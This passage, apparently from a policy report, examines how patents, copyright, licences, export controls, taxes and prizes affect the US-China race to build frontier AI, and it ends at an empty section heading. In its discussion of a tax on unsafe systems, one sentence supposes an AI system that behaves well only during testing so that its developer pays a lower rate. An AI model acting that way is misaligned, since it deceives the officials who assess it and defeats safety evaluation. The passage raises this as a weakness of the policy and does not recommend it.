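Calvin and Leung (2020) pointed out that investors backed AI despite uncertain patents, and this has held up well. The gap in AI investment between the United States and China has since become very large. *Written Testimony of J. John Lee* (2026) cites figures showing that American companies received 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, nearly $200 billion, while Chinese companies received 5%. On a broader measure of private investment, Fortune (2026) reports $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China.

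These figures can't show what would have happened under different patent laws, and they exclude much of Chinese state spending because they cover only private investment. But if uncertainty about patents were driving AI investors abroad, the United States probably wouldn't attract so much private investment.

Evidence on research spending supports the same conclusion. Lee cites a study in which software companies' research budgets stayed the same or rose after the Supreme Court's decisions. Iancu acknowledges studies in which software start-ups more exposed to *Alice* did no worse on average at raising money, but replies that an average does not show who gained and who lost.

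Lee is less convincing on whether the law is predictable. Between 2012 and 2023, the appeals court for patents upheld 85.3% of trial courts' eligibility decisions, and its judges dissented in only 6.5% of cases. Judges therefore mostly agree once they have a case in front of them, but an investor has to guess how they will rule years earlier, before anyone has sued and perhaps before the lawyers have written the patent.

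The case for PERA is stronger in medical diagnostics. Iancu cites an estimate that, after one of the Supreme Court's decisions, investment there was more than $9 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. A company that sells a diagnostic test may have little besides the patent to keep competitors away, whereas a frontier AI developer also has data centres, researchers and unpublished methods.

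### Why patent counts are a poor measure of a national lead

Advocates of stronger patents can point out that China granted 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024 and the United States 12%, according to Futurism's report on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

Calvin and Leung gave three reasons to distrust such comparisons. Most Chinese technology patents were "utility models", which last ten years and require a smaller inventive step than "invention patents". Government subsidies rewarded researchers for filing, regardless of the invention's worth. And many owners soon stopped paying to keep their patents. 61% of utility models and 37% of invention patents lapsed early, compared with 15% of American patents. These rates come from Bloomberg Law's *China Claims More Patents Than Any Country* (2018), which found that owners discarded most Chinese patents by the fifth year.

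The first two problems have shrunk. Schwegman, an American law firm, reports that China granted 3.12 million utility models in 2021 and 2.01 million in 2024. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) gives about 1.46 million for 2025, less than half the peak. Invention patents made up about 31% of all grants that year. The Chinese patent office now checks utility models for an obvious lack of inventiveness and is pressing local governments to end their remaining subsidies for applications and grants. Its main target now counts only "high-value" invention patents. The office still classed about 10% of filings in 2025 as irregular.

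Utility models matter less for AI because they can't protect methods, so a Chinese company could not register the data order as one. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) left utility models out of *AI Patents in the United States and China*. The American patent office's classifier misses more than 60% of AI patents, so they trained a language model to recognise them and applied it to both countries' invention patents. China was still far ahead, with 183,302 AI patents in 2023 against 48,197 in the United States, according to *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

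The lapse rates are also hard to compare directly, because American owners pay to maintain a patent only three times, first at three and a half years, while Chinese owners pay every year and so have more occasions to let it lapse. But even if the old rates applied to 2023 patents, China would keep about 115,000 and the United States about 41,000.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
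| AI invention patents granted, 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 |
| The same after applying the 2018 lapse rates | about 115,000 | about 41,000 |
| Invention applications filed in the other country, all fields, 2023 | 49,740 | 40,380 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

China and the United States are nearly level in patent filings abroad, based on figures from China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026). The paper treats these filings as a better sign of commercial value than domestic ones because they cost more and domestic subsidies affect them less. Chinese applications in the United States equalled only about 3% of those filed in China.

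Chinese AI patents have some value. Fang and colleagues used the movement of companies' share prices when they received patents to estimate what the patents were worth, and found that AI patents were worth more than others in both China and the United States. Private Chinese companies also often cite patents from universities and state-owned enterprises, which suggests that the companies find them useful. However, CNIPA's *China Completes Patent Screening at Universities, Research Institutions to Enhance Commercialization* reports that only 3.9% of Chinese universities' invention patents were in industrial use in 2022. Fang and colleagues also found that Chinese AI inventors rely on American work much more than Americans rely on theirs.

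Patent counts are almost useless for comparing countries' progress on frontier models. Anthropic and DeepSeek apply for few or no AI patents, while Samsung applies for hundreds a year. A ranking of countries based on these counts mostly reflects how large electronics and software companies manage their legal affairs.

### The request for weaker copyright

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to use its AI Action Plan to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of a work without permission. OpenAI's submission argued that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American developers lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

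A person could consistently want stronger patents and weaker copyright, because patents protect what a developer produces and copyright restricts the material it can use. But a race between countries is not by itself a reason for either change, and each would increase the profits of the people asking for it.

American courts decide whether a use is fair by considering its purpose, the kind of work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to AI companies. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he thought training without permission would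 be illegal in many other cases.

A Delaware judge had already rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense in February 2025. The company had used summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. Ross appealed. Its tool did not generate text, so the decision applies less directly to chatbots.

*The New York Times* and other copyright owners are suing OpenAI in New York, where the parties still disputed in late 2026 whether AI training is fair use. *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that on 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court filings in favor of a fair use ruling. One trial court's decision would not bind other trial courts.

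Authors, performers and publishers reply that developers can afford to pay. More than 400 people in film, television and music told the White House in a March 2025 letter that AI companies should negotiate licences, as other industries do. Publishers can also point to deals developers have already signed, such as OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In a May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office argued that supporting both the technology and creative industries would best serve American leadership.

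Chhabria also called the claim that copyright would stop AI "ridiculous". He reasoned that if developers need the works as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

The sums involved partly support this for the largest developers. Lee notes that Anthropic recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round, so its settlement cost about 2% of that. Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025 and later released models that advanced the frontier. But the settlement covered only about half a million books, at roughly $3,000 each. At the same price, the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded would cost over $21 billion, which few other companies could pay.

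Losing the data would be worse than paying for it. If a court ordered a developer to destroy a model, or if many copyright owners refused to license their work at any price, the developer would have to retrain with less material. That could delay American models while Chinese developers carried on. The delay could also be dangerous because, in the race models described earlier, a leader has more reason to hurry when its lead shrinks.

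OpenAI's comparison with China is too simple. Chinese rules from 2023 also forbid generative AI providers to infringe intellectual property when training models, though enforcement may be weak. Japan has expressly permitted most training on copyrighted works since 2019 but has not become a leader in frontier AI. Permission to use data is evidently not enough without computing power, researchers and money.

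### China's draft export controls

Governments can also restrict AI know-how directly. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers running a restricted model overseas, but does not cover giving foreigners access to it through a website, app or programming interface. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

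The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Suppose a Chinese company discovered the data order and the method were on the list. The company might need a licence to share the method with a foreign partner if it had kept it secret, but anyone abroad could use it if the company had published it. The rule could therefore give some companies a reason to publish, although a company that wanted to preserve its lead would still prefer to keep the method secret.

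American export rules also generally exclude published technology. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. So in both countries, the strictest controls apply to knowledge that developers were already trying to keep from their rivals.

### Faster progress or different winners

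PERA would do little to slow Chinese developers, because American patents have no force in China. If an American company patented the data order at home, its American competitors would need permission to use the method, but a Chinese rival could read the published patent and use it in China. The American company could stop the rival only by also getting a Chinese patent, or perhaps by blocking sales of the resulting model in the United States.

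Foreign companies can apply for American patents on the same terms as domestic ones, and Chinese applicants already file nearly 50,000 a year. Wider eligibility in the United States would therefore help them too, just as wider eligibility in China would help Americans. Calvin and Leung mention that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 included strengthening intellectual property protection. Each government can therefore cite the other's reforms as a reason for its own.

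PERA would probably affect frontier developers mainly by changing who pays whom. If it applied to existing patents, OpenAI would find it harder to defend itself by arguing that Many Worlds' patents cover abstract ideas. Patent owners would collect more from developers, and developers with large portfolios would have more to threaten each other with. Developers seem unlikely to train their next models sooner as a result.

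Copyright could have a larger effect on the speed of AI development, but only if developers lost access to important data or smaller developers could not afford it. Copyright costs that the largest companies can pay mostly move money from their investors to authors and publishers. These costs may also protect those companies from new competitors.

The race language is mostly advocacy. Tillis had introduced an earlier version of PERA by 2022, and the Senate had heard 45 witnesses on the subject in 2019, long before the present contest over frontier models. Iancu's leading examples are a camera, a diagnostic test, a driveshaft and a gene therapy. His examples closest to AI are a system for farm data and a program that examines dental images. Yet the Innovation Alliance's *Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) says in its heading that the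 bill will ensure the country "Can Compete With China". Such claims are weak evidence about AI, though that doesn't make the bill a bad one, since unclear rules may well do harm in medicine.

Such language could still affect the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B from adopting it later. If going faster raises a country's chance of being first by ten percentage points, it is worth a tenth of A − B, which the country must weigh against the added danger.

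Export controls that keep the second country from using the technology would lower B and so make speed more attractive. Persuasion can have the same effect, because governments act on what they believe A and B are. A lobbyist who convinces both governments that second place is worthless gives each a reason to accelerate, even if the claim is false and neither changes its patent or copyright law.

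## Using patents and licences to restrain AI development

The bills before Congress may never pass, but owners of patents and copyrights can already decide who uses their work and on what terms. Several writers want to use this power to make AI development safer or slower. It affects only people who need the owner's permission, and they will accept a condition only if they would rather meet it than go without the work.

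Suppose a non-profit owned a patent on the data-ordering method, and the method would save a developer $200 million of the $1 billion it would otherwise spend on training. The developer might agree to outside safety tests costing $50 million in return for a licence. If the non-profit asked for a delay that would cost $1 billion in lost sales, the developer would buy the extra computing power instead.

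### Conditions on gene-editing licences

Biotechnology companies have worked under such conditions for years. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing the DNA of living cells. In September 2016 it announced a licence for the seed company Monsanto that ruled out three uses. Rozen gives Broad's reasons in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Monsanto may not create gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a whole species, because they could disrupt ecosystems. It may not make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. It also may not modify tobacco, except for basic research or to manufacture other products, because smoking is harmful.

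Two years earlier, Broad had licensed the technology to Editas Medicine for treating human disease. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that Editas agreed not to edit human embryos or reproductive cells, and not to modify animals to provide organs for people.

Guerrini and colleagues think such licences have advantages over legislation. A patent owner can act alone, and if it developed the technology, it may be the first to foresee a controversial use. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines. The conditions also end when the patent does, which gives lawmakers up to twenty years to work out permanent rules. But a licence with restrictions sells for less, and the owner has to make ethical judgments on behalf of everyone else.

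Nobody seems to have measured what Broad's conditions achieved, but Broad has kept using them. Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* counts more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014 and still rules out editing the human germline (changes that children inherit). Seed World reports that Broad's joint licences with the seed company Pioneer exclude gene drives and tobacco products for people. Monsanto may not have given up much by accepting the conditions, though, since Rozen notes that no company had sold sterile seeds in the more than thirty years since they were first proposed.

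Broad's licence conditions did not stop scientists from editing embryos. *Harnessing bacterial immunity* describes how researchers reported in 2017 that they had used CRISPR to correct a mutation that causes heart disease in viable human embryos. The next year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally, a charge unrelated to Broad's patents. Broad doesn't require a written licence for academic research. Its conditions mainly affect companies that want to sell products, and those companies are also the easiest infringers to find.

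*Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* (Scheinerman and Sherkow, 2021) concludes that private restrictions may be effective for now but could quickly reverse, because the public has no direct control over the patent owner. Where there are rival owners, the effect of a restriction also depends on whose permission a company needs. Corporate Knights mentions that researchers in Berkeley and Vienna had also applied for a CRISPR patent. If a company needs permission from both owners, either can impose conditions, but if permission from one is enough, the company can choose the more lenient.

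Google's patent on the transformer is probably the closest equivalent in AI to Broad's patents. In 2019 Google could have offered free licences to every developer that met certain safety standards. This condition might have bound even a frontier developer if the patent survived in court and covered the developer's models. No one has reported that Google has tried this.

A licence could also require openness about research instead of forbidding a use. Guerrini and colleagues describe a plan by Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, to enforce patents on gene drives against academics who use the technology without disclosing their plans and the safety issues. An AI patent owner could similarly license any developer that published its safety plans. This would be a small burden on the developer, so even a modest patent might be enough to persuade it to comply.

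### Use restrictions on open models

Developers that release a model's weights often attach rules about what people may do with it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed putting such rules into licences so that courts could enforce them. These behavioural-use licences typically forbid users to spread disinformation, harass people or write malicious software. Meta's Llama models and several of DeepSeek's models have such licences.

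These licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, cite research that found the licences' share grew from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. In their own larger sample from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, 12.1% of licensed models had such a licence. They also built a website that generates these licences. Its users most often chose clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware, and least often those about death or bodily harm.

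It is much harder to find out whether people obey the clauses. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Researchers have instead studied whether licence terms stay attached to a model when someone builds it into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced models into about 136,000 software projects and found that the projects rarely kept restrictive licences.

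| Type of licence on the model | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive (few conditions) | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial use only | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific, usually with use restrictions | 0.4% |

The last figure understates compliance, because application developers can lawfully license their own code differently as long as they pass on the model's terms. But Jewitt and colleagues judged that in 35.5% of cases, developers dropped restrictions by relicensing on permissive terms.

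Licence terms get lost even when they demand little. Permissive licences mostly just require people to keep the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from models that had supplied one properly. These audits check paperwork, but people are unlikely to follow a restriction they never receive.

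Many models have no restrictions to pass on. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence. Alibaba has an acceptable use policy for its Qwen models, but the pages describing the models don't mention it. Most of the Qwen models also come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights however they use the model. Chae and colleagues think a separate policy can hardly override those rights. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a user could reach through a link but never agreed to.

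Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use, but this restriction was hard to enforce. In November 2024, Daily Maverick (2024) carried a Reuters report on Chinese military researchers' use of the model. Meta called any such use unauthorised but had few ways to stop people who already had the weights.

Competition for users also discourages strict terms, because a company that wants outsiders to adopt its model has a reason to drop any condition that its competitors don't impose. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* listed prohibited uses for its Gemma models. In April 2026 Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch to Apache 2.0, so that people could build on the models without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

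The licence may also have no copyright to rest on. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, because weights could count as purely functional and copyright normally requires a human author. The developer would then have to rely on a contract, which binds only the parties to it. If a user posted a model's answers online, a competitor that had never agreed to the terms could train on them. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms, although many people had used image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent, which the terms would prohibit.

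Behavioural-use licences would do almost nothing to slow a frontier developer, because they restrict a model's users, not the company that trains it. Services with more than 700 million users must ask Meta for a separate licence to use Llama. This rule could affect Meta's largest competitors, but those with their own frontier models don't need Llama.

### Copyleft with a shared enforcer

Schmit, Doerr and Wagner's 2023 *Science* article, *Leveraging IP for AI governance*, proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), a way to enforce such conditions. Schmit and Wagner's Undark article, *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, describes how CAITE would work.

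Suppose a university releases a collection of medical images under a CAITE licence. Anyone may use the images for free if they follow a code of conduct, which might require them to assess and disclose the risks of what they build. If a start-up trains a diagnostic model on the images, it has to release the model on the same terms because the licence is copyleft. A software company that adapts the model must follow the code too, even if it has never dealt with the university.

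If the software company hides a serious risk, the university may not have the money or interest to sue. Under CAITE, everyone who uses the licence gives their enforcement powers to a single body. That body could warn the company, fine it or recall the model, and could reward people who report violations. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good" because, like a patent troll, it would collect rights from many owners and make money by pursuing offenders, but it would be accountable to the community of AI developers. They leave open who would run it and where it would be based.

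American courts might not let a CAITE enforcer sue. Righthaven, a company, lost its copyright cases over newspaper articles because the newspapers had given it little more than the right to sue, so developers would probably have to transfer much more to an enforcer. IPWatchdog reports that in *TexasLDPC v. Broadcom*, the appeals court for patents let a licensee sue without the owner, a university, because the licensee had received "all substantial rights" in the patents. The court allowed this even though enforcing patents had become the licensee's business. A CAITE enforcer could ask for similar rights and license the work back to its developer.

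The enforcer would also have less power over offenders than the proposal suggests. A private organisation can claim damages, but it cannot impose a fine unless a law or contract allows it. It could end a licence and seek an order to stop distribution, but it could not retrieve copies of a model already downloaded. If Henderson and Lemley are right about model weights, the conditions might not bind the software company in the example, since a copyleft licence relies on copyright to bind later recipients.

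Schmit and Wagner expect the shared collection of models and data to become so useful that companies would struggle without it. This is plausible for start-ups that build on other people's models. But frontier developers train their own, and they could reuse the methods described in a paper about a CAITE-licensed model without copying anything protected. The enforcer would therefore mostly have power over small companies.

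In *The case for contextual copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) propose a different copyleft licence, for code that frontier developers do use in training. It would let programmers who share their code extend its licence conditions to any model trained on it. A frontier developer would then have to follow the conditions or leave the code out. But if courts decide that training is fair use, the developer won't need a licence. The developer would also lose very little by leaving out one programmer's code, so a large share of programmers would have to adopt the licence for it to be a restraint. And since copyleft is meant to keep work open, the licence might lead to more open models, which Shanklin and colleagues say carry a higher risk of misuse.

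### Buying a patent to keep others from using it

An activist could also patent a technique that makes AI more powerful and refuse to license it to anyone. *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that safety-minded researchers could invent such techniques or a non-profit could buy the patents. The author admits knowing very little about patent law.

The post's main example is FlashAttention, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2022. A simple program for attention, the weighing step in a transformer, writes a huge table of results to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention gives the same answer faster by working through the input in small blocks that fit in a faster part of the chip's memory, without ever storing the whole table. A new applicant can no longer patent the published method, so the example is a hypothetical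 case in which an activist had filed for the patent first.

The patent would probably have passed the eligibility test more easily than most, though a court could still have found it ineligible. The method makes a computer handle its memory better, which is much closer to DeepMind's successful argument in *Desjardins* than to Recentive's schedules.

Developers might have found another method. Google researchers had published a related way to save memory in 2021, which would have limited what the activist could claim and given developers a starting point. An activist who tried to patent every way of computing attention in blocks would also have had to explain how to make all of them work, which Amgen failed to do for its antibodies.

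One commenter on the post suggests patenting many untested ideas and waiting for someone else to make one of them work. This would avoid dangerous research, and American law doesn't require a working prototype. But a patent on a bare idea could fail for the same reason Amgen's did.

Another concern in the post is that developers would use the method secretly. A developer with closed models could probably do so, since the method would not change the models' answers. Companies that distribute software for training models would find it harder to hide, because anyone can inspect free software and many developers use the same programs. Suing those companies would have been the activist's best chance, but a frontier developer with good engineers could then have secretly written its own version.

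Even full compliance might not have caused much delay. If attention takes 30% of training time and FlashAttention makes it three times as fast, training takes a fifth less time, the same saving as with the data order. If computing needs fall to a third each year, a developer without the method again falls about two and a half months behind. With very long inputs, attention might take 80% of the time. The developer would then need 2.1 times as much computing and fall about eight months behind.

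Chinese developers could have read an American patent and used the method in China. The post argues that slowing American developers would still matter because the United States leads in AI. But slowing them would also shrink their lead, which could make them less careful.

Litigation is also expensive. The commenter who raised the problem of secrecy, discussed below, thinks an activist would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI developers took notice. An activist with no products would not have to fear a countersuit, but under *eBay* it would struggle to get an order to stop the infringement. It could argue that money was no substitute because it had never been willing to sell a licence. If the court still awarded only money, the developer could pay and carry on.

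An activist patent would not restrain a US government AI project, because the government could use the patented method even if a court barred private companies from doing so. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 decision that a patent owner can't stop the government from using an invention and can only ask for payment. Scheinerman and Sherkow mention that a military agency used this power in the late 1950s to get a cheaper antibiotic.

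A commenter changed the author's mind by arguing that activists' lawsuits could push AI developers to take out defensive patents on methods they now keep secret, which would reveal those methods to rivals. It is doubtful that developers would respond this way, because defensive patents don't deter a patent owner who has no products to countersue over. But developers could instead publish their methods before an activist could patent them, which would spread the knowledge even faster. The activist's own patent application would also spread it.

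Activist patents are therefore unlikely to stop a frontier developer. The best realistic outcome may be a settlement in which the developer agrees to a cheap safety measure to avoid a long lawsuit. Even this would require a valid patent on an important method and evidence that the developer uses it, and getting the patent might take years.

### A patent pool with safety conditions

Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers form a patent pool whose members agree on ethical standards and license their patents only to companies that follow them. The pool could, for example, refuse to license makers of autonomous weapons and expel a member that broke the rules. Calvin and Leung cite the patent pools used by standards organisations as evidence that similar arrangements can work, but warn that a joint refusal to license could break antitrust law.

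The existing AI patent pool, SAIL, does not appear to have such standards. ip fray's account of it mentions no safety condition, and the press release from the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) says that easier access to patents "accelerates AI development". CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no standards body is involved, so members would first have to decide who should write the safety rules and check compliance.

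Members could agree to add a safety condition to SAIL. Its force would depend on what a member would lose by leaving. Anthropic, which contributes few patents, has more to lose than IBM or Microsoft. But neither company had sued Anthropic before the pool existed, and expulsion is a serious threat only to the extent that other members might then sue. Members might accept outside testing or share information about accidents to stay in the pool, but one that thought it was about to win the race would probably leave rather than accept a long delay.

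OpenAI and Google have less reason to care, because they reached the frontier without joining. To pressure them, the members would have to own patents that the two companies could not avoid infringing, and be willing to sue. Suing would risk countersuits from Google and would end the restraint that frontier developers have shown so far.

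## Proposed legal changes to weaken the incentive to race

A patent owner can pressure only companies that want permission to use its patent. A government can tax a developer's profits, pay its rivals, override its patents or limit how fast it develops AI. Few people have worked out such measures for AI, though other industries offer several models to copy.

### A tax on unsafe systems

Naudé and Dimitri want governments to announce in advance that they will tax whoever builds the first AGI, at a rate that depends on how unsafe the system is. Officials would score the system from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). If the tax rate is 1 minus the score, the builder of the most dangerous system loses the whole prize and the builder of the safest pays nothing.

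The tax shrinks the reward. In their model, a team's competition coefficient (the total investment at which it breaks even) falls from a/c − b to

(1 − t) × a/c − b

In the earlier example, teams A and B each pay 0.1 per unit of investment to compete for a prize of 1. Without a tax, A's coefficient is 6 and B's is 5, so only A invests. With the tax, if both teams expect A's system to score 0.5 and B's to score 0.8, A's coefficient drops to 2 and B's to 3.8, so only B invests, and it invests 3.8. The chance that anyone builds an AGI falls from 60% to 48%, and the only team trying is the safer one. At a tax rate of 75%, A would stop investing even if it had no rival.

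Gan's model gives a similar result if the tax falls only on the extra value that goes to the winner. A flat tax of two thirds on that prize would cut the prize share from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If the government shared the revenue equally among the three developers, a 50% tax would have the same effect. Taxing everything the developers own at the same rate would have no effect, because winning would still be worth the same multiple of losing.

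The weak point is the score, because officials would have to judge a system more capable than any they had seen, and a system that behaved well only during testing could earn its developer a low rate. A developer also pays the tax only if there is no catastrophe, so it mainly penalizes systems that turned out not to be catastrophic. Naudé and Dimitri themselves worry about tax havens. They think governments would eventually have to coordinate worldwide, although this seemed less urgent to them while only a handful of countries did advanced AI research.

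### Second prizes and public contracts

Naudé and Dimitri also recommend a second prize for systems that are advanced but not dominant. They hope this will lead capable teams to invest more in quality and will make the race too expensive for weaker teams.

Their own mathematics makes this a risky way to slow anyone down. If a lesser result is worth α, and a team's technology could at best reach it with probability d, the team's coefficient becomes

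(a + αd)/c − b

A team with a = 0.4, b = 1 and costs of 0.1 per unit would normally invest 3. A second prize of 0.4, which it could win with a probability of up to 0.5, raises its investment to 5 and its chance of building the dominant AGI from 30% to 33%. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this effect and conclude that a second prize makes public control more urgent. In the formula, a tax is equivalent to a negative second prize, so two of their main recommendations have opposite effects. The model does not include safety as a separate choice, so it cannot show whether the extra money would go into quality.

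A second prize looks better in Gan's model, where the gap between winning and losing drives the race. If the government paid each of the two losing developers B, the value of its existing business, the prize share would fall to 0.25, as it does under the two-thirds tax. But the government would have to pay out twice the value of a frontier company, and other companies might join the race just to receive the payment.

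Naudé and Dimitri would award such prizes through public procurement. A government, or a coalition such as the EU, would pay companies to develop AI with certain constraints built in, such as limited autonomy or a ban on the system having goals of its own. They point to two existing European arrangements. In pre-commercial procurement, a public buyer pays several companies to develop competing solutions in stages. In an innovation partnership, the buyer and the chosen companies develop a product together. Either could reduce the number of separate racers by coordinating their work. Naudé and Dimitri say that, taken to its full extent, this approach would amount to nationalising AGI.

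Developers could take a public contract and keep racing with private money. Naudé and Dimitri therefore favour combining procurement with a high tax on unsafe systems. They also expect public contracts to make research more open, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about each other often take more risks.

### Paying inventors without giving them exclusivity

Governments could also replace the patent with a payment. Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) describes how a government might set the price. The government holds an auction for the patent, pays the inventor the price that private bidders offer plus a markup, and lets everyone use the invention. In a few randomly chosen cases, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so that bidders have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. Kremer's idea applies to inventions in general, with medicines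 as a leading example, and no one seems to have worked out a proposal to use it for frontier AI.

If the company with the new data order received $300 million this way, its rivals could use the method at once. The company could no longer block them, but companies would still race because only the first inventor would be paid, and the markup would make being first more valuable. A company that could keep the method secret might also choose not to apply for a patent unless it expected the payment to be worth more than its head start.

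### Compulsory licences and government use

A compulsory licence is a state's permission to use a patent without the owner's consent, usually for payment. TRIPS allows such licences only if the owner receives adequate payment and the licence mainly serves the domestic market. The applicant must normally have tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms first, though governments can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.

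If a court had forced the data order's owner to license it for a small royalty, the owner would have kept part of its reward but lost its power to hold rivals back. That would probably have sped up development. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied the German-owned chemical patents that the United States licensed to American firms after the First World War, and found that American invention in the affected fields rose by about 20%. Such an increase helps a country trying to catch up in chemistry, but it is an argument against the policy for someone worried about an AI race. In Gan's model, for example, letting a fourth developer reach the frontier makes all the developers race harder.

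A compulsory licence also covers only what is in the patent, so the owner doesn't have to share the unpublished know-how that gives frontier developers most of their advantage.

Government use works in a similar way, except that the state or its contractors use the invention. Kapczynski and Kesselheim proposed it for expensive medicines in *Government Patent Use* (2016). Calvin and Leung discuss the American government's existing power to use patented AI inventions, but not as a way to slow a race. Government use would remove one legal obstacle to a government AI project, which might replace several private racers or become another one. Nobody seems to have proposed either measure to slow AI development.

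### Refusing patents to protect public order

TRIPS lets countries refuse patents on inventions whose commercial use they need to prevent to protect "*ordre public*" or morality, including human life and health. European patent law has a similar exclusion. *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* examines this exclusion for AI surveillance, but there seems to be no detailed proposal to apply it to methods for training frontier models. Refusing patents on those methods would aim to reduce the reward for inventing them.

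If a country refuses to patent an invention, people can still use it, and no patent holder can forbid them. TRIPS generally requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology, and it ties this exclusion to a real need to prevent commercial use. A country that allowed companies to sell frontier models would therefore struggle to justify refusing patents on how to train them.

The United States has no general patent exclusion of this kind, but it has one for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and let inventors apply for a government award instead. The same law gave the government ownership of fissionable material and control over secret information about it. These powers kept private companies out of the weapons business. A ban on AI patents without comparable control over chips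 or research would lack the measures that made the nuclear law effective.

### Requiring developers to share safety methods

Bostrom favours openness about safety methods, and Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety problems, but neither paper calls for a law to force companies to share. US law already compels sharing in other fields. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a patent owner to license a method on reasonable terms if another company needs it to meet certain emission limits and has no reasonable alternative, and if competition would otherwise suffer. Pesticide law goes further by letting later applicants rely on the safety tests of the company that first registered a chemical, after an initial period of exclusive use, as long as they pay for them. Arbitrators settle the price if the companies can't agree.

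Under an AI version, a developer that found a reliable way to detect deception in its models might have to teach the method to its rivals for a fee. Each developer would then know more about safety at every stage and have less to gain from neglecting it.

In Gan's model, if every month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed of development would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Doubling the productivity of safety research would lower the chance to 44%, even with developers racing as fast as they could. In the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk, but the remaining reduction is still large and exceeds what most other measures in the model achieve.

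The harder problem is deciding what counts as a safety method. Training models with human feedback, for example, made them less likely to produce harmful answers and also far better products. A law that required developers to share such methods would bring followers closer to the leader. A narrower law would let developers avoid sharing their best work by classifying it as capability research. Forced sharing could also reduce the incentive to look for safety methods, unless developers received generous fees for sharing them.

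Developers might challenge the law as an unlawful taking of their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in pesticide data can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the pesticide statute made clear how the government would use it. An AI law that set its terms in advance would therefore be easier to defend.

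Companies can also use sharing agreements to hide that they are doing less. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to share patents on pollution controls, accusing them of using it to avoid competing to clean up exhaust fumes. The carmakers settled. They had allegedly slowed the development of safety equipment, but antitrust law now also hinders AI companies that want to slow the development of the dangerous product itself.

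### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

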